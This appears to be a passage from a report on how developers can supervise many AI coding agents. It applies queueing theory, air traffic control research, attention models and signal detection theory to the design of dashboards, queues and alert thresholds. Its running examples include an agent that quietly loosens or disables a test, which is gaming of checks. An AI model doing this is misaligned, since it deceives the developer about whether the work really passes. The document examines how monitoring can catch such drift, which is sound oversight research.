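Part of the limit is arithmetic and would apply even to a supervisor who never got tired. Suppose agents send requests at random times, and the supervisor handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Each request takes 4 minutes on average, but some take much less and some much more.

Let *S* be the average handling time, *u* the utilization and *W* the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request. A new request has to wait for all those ahead of it. If there are *L* of these on average, including the one in progress, then *W* = *L* × *S*. The average number of requests present, *L*, equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays, which is *W* + *S*. The arrival rate multiplied by *S* is the utilization. Putting these together gives *W* = *u*(*W* + *S*), or

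W = S × u / (1 − u)

When each request takes 4 minutes, the average wait is 4 minutes at 50% utilization (7.5 requests an hour), about 9 minutes at 70% (10.5 an hour) and 36 minutes at 90% (13.5 an hour). The first three extra requests an hour add about 5 minutes to the wait, and the next three add about 27. The wait grows faster as utilization rises, with no threshold at 70%, so the right limit depends on how much delay is acceptable.

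The formula assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short requests are common and long ones rare. This is also why a request already in progress still needs 4 more minutes on average. Waits would be half as long if every request took exactly 4 minutes, and longer if the times varied more than the formula assumes. Suppose nine requests in ten take 1 minute and the tenth is a code review that takes 31. The average is still 4 minutes, but at 70% utilization the average wait is about 28 minutes, because quick questions wait behind reviews. A developer's mix of requests may well be closer to this.

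The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, but they often don't. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites a test of remote driving in which an intervention took 161 seconds on average. If four vehicles need help at once, the last one waits more than 8 minutes. Coding agents can also need help at the same time, for instance when a test server they all depend on goes down.

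Staggering the work helps to some extent. Nickerson and Skiena simulated vehicles that needed the operator's full attention on certain parts of a route, and scheduled them so that no two needed it at once. When these parts made up 30% of the route, the fan-out equation predicted that one operator could handle 3.3 vehicles. The best schedules they found achieved the equivalent of 2.8 when the vehicles took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one. Scheduling agents is harder for a developer, because nobody knows in advance where an agent will need help.

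### Why a fixed group of agents behaves better

The formula is too pessimistic for most developers because it assumes an unlimited source of requests, which keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. An agent waiting for an answer raises no new requests, so a developer with six agents can never have more than six waiting at once. As the queue grows, fewer agents are left to add to it.

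The table shows the effect for agents that work for an average of 20 minutes and then need an average of 4 minutes of help. These are the times from the earlier fan-out example, except that both now vary at random. The last column gives the wait at the same utilization if requests came from an unlimited number of agents.

| Agents | Developer's utilization | Average wait, minutes | Agents working, on average | Wait with an unlimited source, minutes |
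|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 | 4.0 | 17 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 | 4.6 | 53 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.7 | 4.9 | 214 |

With perfect timing, six agents would keep the developer fully busy, with five working at any moment and none ever waiting. With random timing, only four are working on average, and the developer is idle a fifth of the time. Going from six agents to ten recovers most of the lost work, but it nearly triples the wait and leaves the developer almost no idle time. A developer following the 70% guideline would supervise at most about five agents.

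A developer who starts a new agent whenever all the existing ones are waiting loses this protection, because the number of possible requests is then unlimited. The calculation also leaves out agents that drift without asking for anything. It assumes that the developer answers as quickly and as well at 98% utilization as at 60%, but the experiments on busy operators give good reason to doubt this.

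### How air traffic control limits load

Air traffic managers try to prevent overload before the aircraft arrive. In the United States, one controller or a small team handles a block of airspace called a sector, and each sector has a traffic threshold called the monitor alert parameter. Its starting value depends on how long flights usually spend in the sector, and the facility adjusts it for local conditions. When software forecasts more aircraft than the threshold, it alerts the traffic managers. They may reroute or delay some flights, add staff, or allow the extra traffic if they decide that the controller can cope.

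The number of aircraft only roughly indicates a controller's workload. Lee and colleagues note that a controller has to keep track of the aircraft passing through, those changing altitude, and the potential conflicts between them. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 make 190. Hardly any of those pairs matter if all the aircraft are flying level along parallel routes, but a few aircraft climbing and descending across each other's paths can occupy a controller completely. Researchers have therefore developed complexity measures, often called "dynamic density", that add factors such as altitude changes and converging paths to the aircraft count. For AI agents, comparable factors might be how many are editing the same files, how many are close to an irreversible action, and how many projects they belong to.

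When a sector gets too busy, the facility can split it between two controllers, then merge the halves when traffic is light. But every flight that crosses the new boundary needs a handover, and a very small sector leaves little time to resolve a conflict. Nickerson and Skiena propose a more flexible arrangement for remote vehicles, modelled on call centres, in which one supervisor watches many vehicles and passes each problem to the next free operator in a pool. When two people are each busy 70% of the time with 4-minute requests, sharing one queue instead of keeping two cuts the agents' average wait from about 9 minutes to just under 4. This assumes either person can handle any request equally fast, which is unlikely when only one of them knows what the agent was supposed to do.

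Controllers also change how they work as traffic grows. In quiet periods, a controller may offer a pilot a shortcut or a preferred altitude. In busy periods, the controller keeps flights on standard routes, handles them as a stream, and spends less time on each, so workload rises more slowly than traffic. The controller gives up efficiency but still maintains the minimum separation between aircraft. A busy developer can also save time by giving every agent standard instructions and similar tasks. But the easiest thing to cut is checking finished work, which is the developer's equivalent of maintaining separation.

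An agent dashboard could use the same kind of forecast. If it estimated when each agent would finish, it could warn the developer that three reviews are likely to arrive in the next ten minutes. The developer could then hold back a fourth task until those reviews are done.

### More agents, or more kinds of agent

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study from Coventry University. The estimates vary partly because most experiments mix monitoring with intervening, and interventions differ greatly in length and difficulty. In this study, 24 people only monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting. According to the university's summary, monitoring five vehicles keeps operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. The number should be lower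 if the operator also has to solve the vehicles' problems.

A supervisor's workload seems to depend more on interventions than on the number of vehicles on the screen. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, analysed a NASA experiment in which each pilot supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones. Occasionally part of the airspace closed, and the pilot had to reroute two or four drones. The fleet size never changed, yet models based on the pilots' interventions distinguished high ratings of mental demand from low ones about 75% of the time. The most useful predictors were how soon the pilot sent the first new route and how many routes the pilot sent. The models drew on only ten pilots, who gave their commands aloud to a researcher at the controls, so the exact accuracy is unreliable. The experiment fixed the ratio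 at 12 drones per pilot, so the ratio isn't evidence of how delivery companies staff their fleets.

Fleet size still matters when more vehicles bring more work. *A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations* (Nneji, 2019) simulated railway and airline dispatchers and measured their workload as utilization. Of the staffing and design factors in the simulation, fleet size had the largest effect on workload and performance. Shift schedules and the dispatcher's strategy had some of the smallest effects.

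Dividing attention makes supervision harder even when the amount of work stays the same. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, had 12 students at Tsinghua University work with two kinds of automated assistant. One recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a task, and the other kept a ship on its path. The students did the same number of tasks with one assistant at a time and with two at once. Supervising two raised their average workload rating (NASA-TLX) from 40 to 48 and lowered their self-rated situation awareness from 25 to 17. With two assistants, awareness was lower still if they were of different kinds. Mixing the kinds raised workload by less than 3 points, much less than adding a second assistant did.

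In a second experiment with 22 students, Xu and colleagues varied how much the assistants explained. The basic version gave a recommendation or flagged an abnormal reading. The fuller version also showed the calculation behind the recommendation or helped to diagnose the fault. With the fuller version, workload fell from about 42 to 36, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%. The lower workload is encouraging because extra information on a display can add to the work. But the fuller version also did part of the students' thinking for them, which may explain the improvement better than a greater understanding of the assistant does. The awareness scores in both experiments are only self-ratings.

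### Workload has a history

The same number of agents can feel harder or easier to monitor depending on how many came before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones flying in a flock. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones varied between clips, so Hunt and colleagues could compare, for example, ten drones after a clip of eight with ten drones after another clip of ten.

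After a small increase in the number, people rated the workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier load remained. These differences disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues think a large change jolts people and resets their sense of the task. Small changes had no clear effect on accuracy, but large increases lowered it and large decreases raised it.

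They suggest adding robots a few at a time and removing them in large groups. For AI agents, this is a hypothesis at best. The effects were modest and lasted from one clip to the next, and people may have given ratings close to their previous one, which would produce the same pattern. A developer who goes from eight agents to six also still has unfinished thoughts about the two that are gone, which a seven-second clip can't reproduce.

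### Too little to do

Christin Hart's *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010) studied people who supervised a network of unmanned vehicles for several hours while an automated planner did most of the work. The required workload varied but was always low. Regardless of the requirement, participants drifted towards a similar level of utilization, well above what the task needed. They were also distracted most of the time, and their attention to the mission declined each hour.

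Compared with an earlier study at moderate workload, some participants did worse at low workload and others did better. Those who paid more attention did better, especially at tracking targets. Those who kept busy did better at finding and destroying targets but hindered the automation's tracking. A bored supervisor may get in the way of a system that would have done better alone. A developer watching a single slow agent can likewise hinder it by interrupting with new instructions, or can start reading the news and miss its question.

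Hart's results also complicate the 70% limit. If people fill their time regardless of need, high measured utilization doesn't prove that the agents needed that much attention. Anyone measuring utilization from a dashboard's logs should separate the interactions that agents requested from those the developer started.

### What spare time is worth

Spare time can improve results if the supervisor uses it to visit agents before they need help. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo drew this idea, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, from an experiment in which 48 people searched for simulated bombs and mines with a team of robots. Sixteen worked alone and the others in pairs. In the harder condition, with 14 robots, people in pairs each controlled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. They also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt 27% less time pressure. Yet a pair found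 only 30.5 mines on average, compared with 28 for one person. Whetten and colleagues explain that the mines got harder to find as the search went on, so the pairs had little chance to improve their results with their spare capacity.

In one simulation, each robot's performance rose steadily while the operator attended to it and fell steadily afterwards. An operator with ten robots, the most the fan-out equation allowed in this case, reached each one just as its performance hit the acceptable minimum. An operator with fewer robots could return to each one sooner and keep them all well above the minimum. Total performance was highest with five robots, which left 50% of the operator's capacity free.

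Whetten and colleagues point out that the 50% figure follows from their simulation's assumptions. The simulated operator makes no mistakes and loses no time switching, and extra attention always helps a robot until it reaches its maximum. Extra attention does help an agent that is drifting, since an early visit to the agent that loosened a test would have prevented the need for later repairs, but the agent doing a routine upgrade gains nothing from a visit. The slack a developer should keep therefore depends on how often agents go wrong without stopping.

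### The "AI brain fry" survey

In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about their use of AI. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) published the results in Harvard Business Review as *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. They define “brain fry” as mental tiredness from using or supervising AI tools more than a person's mind can handle. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it. Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches and slower decisions.

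Supervision appears to be the most tiring part of working with AI. According to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*, workers whose AI tools needed close monitoring reported more mental effort and fatigue, and 19% more information overload, than those whose tools needed less. Self-rated productivity rose from one tool to two, rose slightly more with three, and fell beyond that. About a quarter of workers in marketing reported brain fry, as did 17% in engineering and software development. Those with brain fry scored 39% higher on a measure of how often they made major errors.

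These answers are good evidence that a sizeable minority of workers feel worn out and blame AI, but they can't establish how many agents are too many. The question asked whether the fatigue had ever happened, so one afternoon of it counts the same as a year. It also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI or a heavy week was responsible. Respondents estimated their own errors and productivity, and a tired person may remember more mistakes without having made more. People who use four tools probably have different jobs from those who use one, and a tool in this survey could be anything from a chatbot to an agent.

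Bedard and colleagues recommend limiting how many agents each worker oversees. To choose that limit, a company could vary the number of agents for the same people over several weeks, and record the errors in their finished work and how tired they feel.

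## Deciding which agent to look at next

A person who supervises several agents can look at only one at a time. Since about 1950, researchers have studied how people divide their glances, mostly using instrument panels, and their models predict fairly well what a supervisor will look at. Deciding which agent should get attention first is a separate problem, which a supervisor or a program can treat as a calculation. Software that makes this choice for people has had mixed results.

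### Looking at whatever moves

Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, described an operator who samples many sources in turn, because the eyes can look at only one place at a time. Senders used signal theory to predict how often an ideal observer would look at each source. If a signal contains frequencies of up to *W* cycles per second, the observer needs at least 2*W* samples per second to reconstruct it. *W* is the signal's bandwidth, or roughly how fast it changes, so an ideal observer would look twice as often at a dial whose pointer moves twice as fast.

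In a test of this theory, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a mark. Their glances per second at each dial closely followed the line 0.05 + 2.44*W*. Later experiments with six dials gave a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61*W*. On that line, the fastest dial got 0.47 glances a second when the theory required 0.96, and the slowest got 0.20 when it required only 0.06.

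Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker, and found almost the same line. They also found that where students looked depended on what the pointers were doing at that moment, not only on how fast each dial usually moved. Students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the mark as when it was 45 degrees away, and a sudden fast movement drew their eyes even to a dial that was usually slow. They were apparently picking up movement from the corner of the eye. A later experiment with 33 people supports this explanation. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) found that people no longer spread their attention effectively when their peripheral vision was blocked.

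The arrangement of the dials also affected where students looked. Glances rose steeply with bandwidth when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen (a slope of 1.00), but less steeply when they were in the corners (0.44), because students kept looking at the slow dials in the middle.

These habits suit dials better than agents. A pointer has to move before it can cross a mark, so movement is a reasonable guide to where something may happen. But an agent that has stopped to ask a question prints nothing new, while one doing a routine upgrade may print hundreds of lines a minute. Frequent glances are also a poor sign of importance. A 1950 study of 40 pilots used the number of glances at an instrument to measure its importance, but a later reviewer suggested that the pilots may just have been following the faster pointers. Similarly, a log of the windows a developer looks at most could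 reflect which ones change fastest.

### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined these influences in a model called SEEV, after its four terms. Salience (S) is how much something stands out. Effort (EF) is the work of getting to it, such as moving the eyes or head. Expectancy (EX) is how often the viewer expects something new there, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth. Value (V) is how important the information is, or how costly it would be to miss. Versions of the model differ in how they combine expectancy and value. The simplest adds them:

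P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is the chance that the person looks at area A, and the lowercase letters are weights. With simple ratings, the formula gives a score rather than a true probability, but dividing each area's score by the total gives its predicted share of glances.

Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and where pilots looked in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator. Designers can also use the model to compare screen layouts, as Steelman and McCarley (2017) propose in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*.

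Suppose the four agents from the opening example are on one screen, and the agent doing the routine upgrade prints a block of red warnings about an old software library. The warnings need no action. The table uses invented ratings from 0 to 3 and sets every weight to 1.

| Agent | S | EF | EX | V | Score | Share of glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records: waiting for an answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 21% |
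| Page layout: finished, not reviewed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7% |
| Routine upgrade: harmless red warnings | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 43% |
| Slow report: has loosened a test | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 29% |

The upgrade agent gets the most attention, although it is the only one that needs nothing from the developer. The agent working on the slow report has the most serious problem, but its window shows ordinary scrolling text, and the developer would have to open a list of changes to find the loosened test. Its 29% share of attention also makes the supervision look better than it is, because glancing at scrolling text would not reveal the problem.

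Pilots also have trouble noticing quiet events. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) drew on 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events, and noted that many accidents resulted partly from a failure to notice something unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of vision.

A designer can directly change two of the four terms, salience and effort. Printing the upgrade warnings in grey would lower that agent's salience to 1 and its score to 4. Showing a mark in the main window whenever the report agent edits a test would raise that agent's salience to 3 and cut its effort to 1, for a score of 8, half of the new total. Software can easily detect that a test file has changed, even if it can't tell whether the change was legitimate. Deciding how many such edits to mark is a matter of setting alert thresholds.

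### Ranking agents by the cost of delay

SEEV predicts where people will look, which may not be where they should. Carbonell's 1966 model, described by Eisma and colleagues, was an early attempt to work out where they should look. Looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, so the best policy is to look at the one that is riskiest to ignore. The risk is the chance that an instrument will pass its limit multiplied by the severity of the consequences, and that chance grows with the time since the person last looked at it.

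The glances Carbonell described were all brief, but dealing with an agent may take anywhere from a few seconds to an hour, so a ranking of agents has to include the time each one needs. If *c* is the expected loss from each minute's delay and *t* is the number of minutes of attention required, the supervisor should take the agents in descending order of *c* / *t*.

Comparing two agents, A and B, shows why. Dealing with A first makes B wait *t*A minutes longer, for a loss of *c*B × *t*A. Dealing with B first makes A wait *t*B minutes longer, for a loss of *c*A × *t*B. A should go first if *c*B × *t*A is smaller, which means that *c*A / *t*A is larger than *c*B / *t*B. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order lowers the total loss, so the list sorted by *c* / *t*, highest first, has the lowest total loss.

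The next table applies the rule to the four agents, showing how many minutes of work are lost for each minute of delay. The unanswered question holds up two tasks, so the loss is 2 minutes. The layout agent is idle, so the loss is 1 minute. The developer thinks there is a one in five chance that the report agent has gone wrong. If it has, each further minute wastes a minute of its work and adds two minutes of repairs, so the expected loss is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 minutes. The upgrade agent has a one in fifty chance of the same problem.

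| Agent | Cost per minute of delay | Attention needed, minutes | Cost of delay per minute of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Slow report | 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Page layout | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Routine upgrade | 0.06 | 3 | 0.02 |

Each minute of delay loses more work for the layout agent than for the report agent, but reviewing the layout would keep the other agents waiting for ten minutes. Working through the list from top to bottom loses about 23 minutes of work in total, while taking the agents in order of their SEEV scores, with the red warnings first, would lose about 38.

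The ranking ignores how long an agent has already waited. Fairness between agents has no value, so they don't need to be checked in order of longest wait, like people in a queue. The ranking also favours agents that are quicker to check. If the dashboard listed every changed test, checking the report agent would take half a minute instead of three minutes. That agent's figure would then rise from 0.2 to 1.2, moving it to the top.

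The weak point in this ranking is the one-in-five chance that the report agent has gone wrong. If the real chance is below one in ten, the layout review should come first, and no developer can estimate the chance that precisely. Losses from delay don't always grow at a steady rate either, since an agent about to delete files needs to be checked before it does so. A dashboard can calculate these losses reasonably well from its logs for agents that are waiting, but for agents that may be drifting it has to rely on rough guesses, based for example on how often similar tasks went wrong before.

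### Restless bandits

The sorting rule orders only the work that exists now, so it doesn't account for what the agents will do next. For example, a robot that is fine now may be about to enter a place where robots often get stuck. Operations researchers call this kind of problem a restless bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player has several machines and can play only some of them at a time, and the machines are called restless because they keep changing even when no one is playing them.

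*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a fleet of delivery robots. Each robot works through a sequence of tasks and is either running normally or stuck. At each time step, a normal robot may finish its task, stay on it or get stuck, with known probabilities. A stuck robot stays stuck until an operator helps. An operator can also help a normal robot, which changes its probabilities. In the simulations, each time step added a penalty of 2 for a normal robot and 4 for a stuck one, plus 0.75 if an operator was helping.

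In principle, a computer can work out the best choice for every combination of robot states, but there are too many of them. A robot with seven tasks has 15 possible states, so ten such robots have about 577 billion combinations. Dahiya and colleagues instead used the Whittle index, which considers each robot separately. Imagine that an operator's help carries an extra charge for each time step. The index is the charge at which helping the robot is just as good as leaving it alone:

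index = C₀ − C₁ + γ(F₀ − F₁)

Here C₀ and C₁ are the costs of the current step without and with help, F₀ and F₁ are the expected future costs (including later charges for help), and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If a robot is stuck and help would reduce its expected future cost from 30 to 24, the index is 4 − 4.75 + 0.99 × 6, or about 5.2. Available operators go to the robots with the highest positive indexes. A robot heading for a difficult stretch can outrank one that is already stuck if helping it now would save more.

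The method works only if raising the charge never turns a state in which the robot is better left alone into one in which it needs help. This condition held for at least 94% of the random problems that Dahiya and colleagues generated. In small simulations, with up to four robots and two operators, the index method performed within 13% of the best possible. In larger ones it beat several simpler policies, the worst of which was helping stuck robots in random order. With three operators and nine robots, the index method made its choice in under two millionths of a second, while a method that looked two steps ahead took 62 seconds.

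This works only if the software sees the true state of every robot at every step and knows each robot's chances of success and failure with and without help. It also requires that all the operators are equally good, the robots don't affect each other, and switching between them takes no time. AI agents break most of these conditions. A developer could estimate some of the probabilities from past tasks, but the software's records would show the agent that loosened a test as running normally. Agents that edit the same files also affect each other. Finally, the simulated operator goes wherever the software points, immediately and without confusion, which a real person may not manage.

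### When software directs the operator

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether software can direct people's attention without making them less efficient. Participants supervised simulated robots searching an office building for victims. The participants' main job was to spot victims in the camera images and mark them on a map. They also had to steer broken-down robots out of trouble.

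In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One display had no alarms. Another listed every robot in trouble and let the operator choose. A third showed only the oldest alarm, and revealed the next one after the operator fixed that robot. All breakdowns were equally hard to fix, so in theory the order shouldn't have mattered and the two alarm displays should have worked equally well.

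With free choice, robots in trouble waited a total of 933 seconds for the operator to select them, versus 1,120 seconds with single alarms and 1,210 with no alarms. Only the difference between free choice and no alarms was statistically significant. When victims appeared on a robot's camera, they waited a total of 1,303 seconds for the operator to select that robot with free choice, significantly less than the 1,548 with single alarms. With no alarms, this wait was 1,559 seconds, hardly longer than with single alarms. Operators found about the same number of victims with all three displays.

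The second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of breakdown, some much quicker to repair than others. Lewis and colleagues compared letting operators choose freely with two displays that showed one alarm at a time, either the oldest or the one with the shortest expected repair. Shortest-first is the cost-of-delay rule when all delays are equally harmful. In theory it clears the most breakdowns, so it should have produced the best results unless the operators were already following it on their own.

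| | Free choice | Shortest repair first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False marks on the map | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Time taken to mark victims, seconds | 389 | 478 | 583 |

Shortest-first did no better than free choice at fixing breakdowns, and with it operators took longer to mark a victim after selecting the robot, though the difference fell just short of significance. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch tasks less efficiently when they haven't chosen the next task themselves. The software may send them to a distant part of the map, where they have to work out the situation from scratch. The software's choice may also conflict with what they intended to do, so they ignore it.

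That explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it directly. The single-alarm displays took away the operator's choice and also hid the other robots' problems, so either change could be responsible. A list that showed every alarm but fixed the order would separate the two effects. Directing operators' attention also had advantages. Operators with free choice missed the most victims, perhaps because choosing robots took attention away from the cameras, and they reported more frustration. The oldest-first order had the clearest disadvantage. Operators using it fixed 12% fewer breakdowns than those with free choice, so a poor order did more harm than the loss of choice itself.

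### Advice that made scheduling worse

Advice can also fail when the operator is free to ignore it. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell studied how operators managed their schedules in a four-drone experiment. The display that highlighted busy periods also recommended delaying a target's deadline to spread out the work. Operators could request a delay with any of the displays. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one at the last moment never did.

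The recommendations did no measurable harm in the quieter session, but in the busier one, operators who received them scored lower than even the group with a plain table of times. These operators requested an average of 27 delays, more than any other group. The software considered each conflict separately, so accepting its advice could create a new conflict later. Busy operators also treated a predicted overload 15 minutes away as seriously as one in the next five minutes, although the more distant prediction was much less reliable.

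Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) blame the highlighting for these operators' fixation on improving the whole schedule in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a longer report on the experiment. Users of the plain table couldn't easily see distant conflicts, so they dealt with the next deadline and did reasonably well. With three people per display, this is weak evidence for a general rule, and the only statistically significant difference in the longer report was between the recommendations and management by exception. But operators using the timeline without highlights or advice did not make as many requests, so those additions were probably at fault.

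Cummings and Mitchell also saw two ways of coping with overload. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another kept trying to run all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger area. That operator recovered only after giving up on part of the fleet. These are individual cases, but a developer can copy the first operator with less risk than a drone operator can, because pausing two agents usually only delays their work.

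### A ranked queue, a suggestion or a forced order

A dashboard can use a ranking in three ways. It can list all the agents in order and let the developer pick, it can recommend one agent to deal with next, or it can show one agent at a time and hold back the rest.

For a handful of agents, the ranked list is the safest choice. It keeps the overview that the single-alarm displays removed, and the developer can overrule it using information the software doesn't have. For example, a developer who has just answered a question about the customer database might sensibly take another question about it next, while the details are fresh, even if a different project ranks slightly higher. Each entry should show the reason for its rank and the expected time, such as "blocks two tasks, about 2 minutes", so that the developer can see when the ranking is wrong. It is better not to sort the list by age,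 as an inbox does.

Recommending an agent adds little when the first choice on the list is obvious, but it could help a developer who is too busy to compare ten entries. The drone experiment suggests limiting the recommendation to the next decision. Forecasts of busy periods call for the same caution. They can help a developer decide to hold back a new task, but they do harm if the developer spends ten minutes rearranging the schedule in response.

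A forced queue makes most sense for requests that are short, similar and easy to rank, such as a batch of routine permissions. Lewis and colleagues think forced queues might outperform free choice when there are so many requests that choosing becomes difficult, as could happen to someone supervising 50 agents. They tested no more than eight robots, so this is still a guess.

None of these designs will bring up the agent that loosened a test if the queue contains only agents that have asked for something. The dashboard would have to add its own checks to the queue. One way to order them, based on Carbonell's model, is to move an agent up the queue the longer nobody has looked at it, and faster if its task is important or similar tasks have gone wrong before.

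## Which alerts to raise and how loudly

An agent that goes wrong without asking for help reaches the developer's queue only if the dashboard has a detector, software that monitors agents and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Every detector misses some problems and flags some harmless actions, and its designer has to decide how many of each to accept. The most useful field evidence on that decision comes from air traffic control, where researchers have compared more than a thousand alerts with how controllers responded.

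### The cost of catching rare problems

Signal detection theory sorts a detector's decisions into four kinds. Flagging a harmful action is a hit, and failing to flag one is a miss. Flagging a harmless action is a false alarm, and not flagging one is a correct rejection.

A typical detector gives each action a suspicion score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Harmful actions tend to score higher, but their scores overlap with those of harmless actions, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also raises more false alarms. Catching more without adding false alarms requires a more sensitive detector, meaning one whose scores for harmful and harmless actions overlap less.

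Even a sensitive detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest gives 9 hits and about 200 false alarms. Only 9 of about 209 alerts are true, or 4%, although the detector is right about 98% of all actions. If *b* is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

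share of alerts that are true = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 10, 83% of the same detector's alerts would be true. A detector can therefore do well in a test full of planted faults and still annoy users with false alarms in daily use, where faults are rarer.

The table shows what happens if the designer moves this detector's threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width.

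| Threshold | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 1,560 | 0.6% |
| Middle | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| High | 6 | 10 | 37% |

If a false alarm takes two minutes to check, lowering the threshold from high to middle adds over six hours of checking and catches three more harmful actions, or about two hours of checking for each one. Lowering it again, from middle to low, adds about 45 hours and catches roughly one more. The middle threshold is therefore worthwhile for mistakes that take half a day to repair. The low threshold makes sense only for disasters, and only if people still check properly after a thousand false alarms.

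The timing of alerts is another compromise. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, point out that radar software has to look far enough ahead to give controllers time to react, but if it looks too far ahead, it flags aircraft that were about to turn anyway. Similarly, a coding agent might disable a test while hunting for a bug and restore it three minutes later. An immediate alert would interrupt the developer unnecessarily, but if the alert comes after half an hour, other changes might already depend on the disabled test.

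### False alerts and nuisance alerts

An alert can be useless even when the detector works correctly. *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control Phase 2* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) gives the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast rather than a fire. The handbook calls this a nuisance alarm and reserves "true false alarm" for a signal that sounds when nothing has crossed its threshold.

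A false alert about an AI agent might report a deleted file when the agent had only moved it. Nuisance alerts are more varied. The agent may really have loosened a test, but at the developer's request. The developer may already be reading the change when the alert arrives, or may have dismissed the same alert ten minutes earlier. The alert may be about a colleague's agent. Allendoerfer and colleagues list close equivalents of all these cases in radar rooms, along with alerts that are louder or longer than they need to be.

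Better detection reduces false alerts but not nuisance alerts. To prevent those, the software needs information about what the supervisor has asked for, seen and done, which radar systems mostly lack. Ruskin and colleagues explain that a controller can't tell the system that they have spotted a conflict and dealt with it, so the alert goes off anyway. An agent dashboard has more of this information because it holds the developer's instructions and can record which changes they have opened.

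### How controllers respond to alerts

In June 2006, after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna earlier that year, FAA managers asked for a study of alerts that controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or acted on properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues collected radar data and voice recordings from en route facilities, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. They checked what controllers had said on the radio about 607 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to get too close, and 178 low-altitude warnings.

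| | Number | No response | Estimated unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, en route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict alerts, terminal | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Low-altitude warnings, en route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Low-altitude warnings, terminal | 132 | 61% | 87% |

When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time, compared with 68% for low-altitude warnings. The estimates in the last column match the share of alerts that got no response plus the share that came after the controller had already acted. For en route conflict alerts, that is 62% plus two-thirds of the remaining 38%.

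This way of counting probably overstates the waste. A controller who looks at an alert and correctly decides to wait has still had a useful second check, and recordings don't show whether the controller did this or overlooked the alert and was lucky. But other evidence suggests that most of the alerts were unnecessary. None of the roughly 2,000 alerts from which these were drawn led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a failure to keep aircraft properly separated. Of the en route conflict alerts, 31% lasted 12 seconds or less, although a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to react. About half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts were on military, training or similar flights, and many of their pilots had agreed their movements with the controller beforehand.

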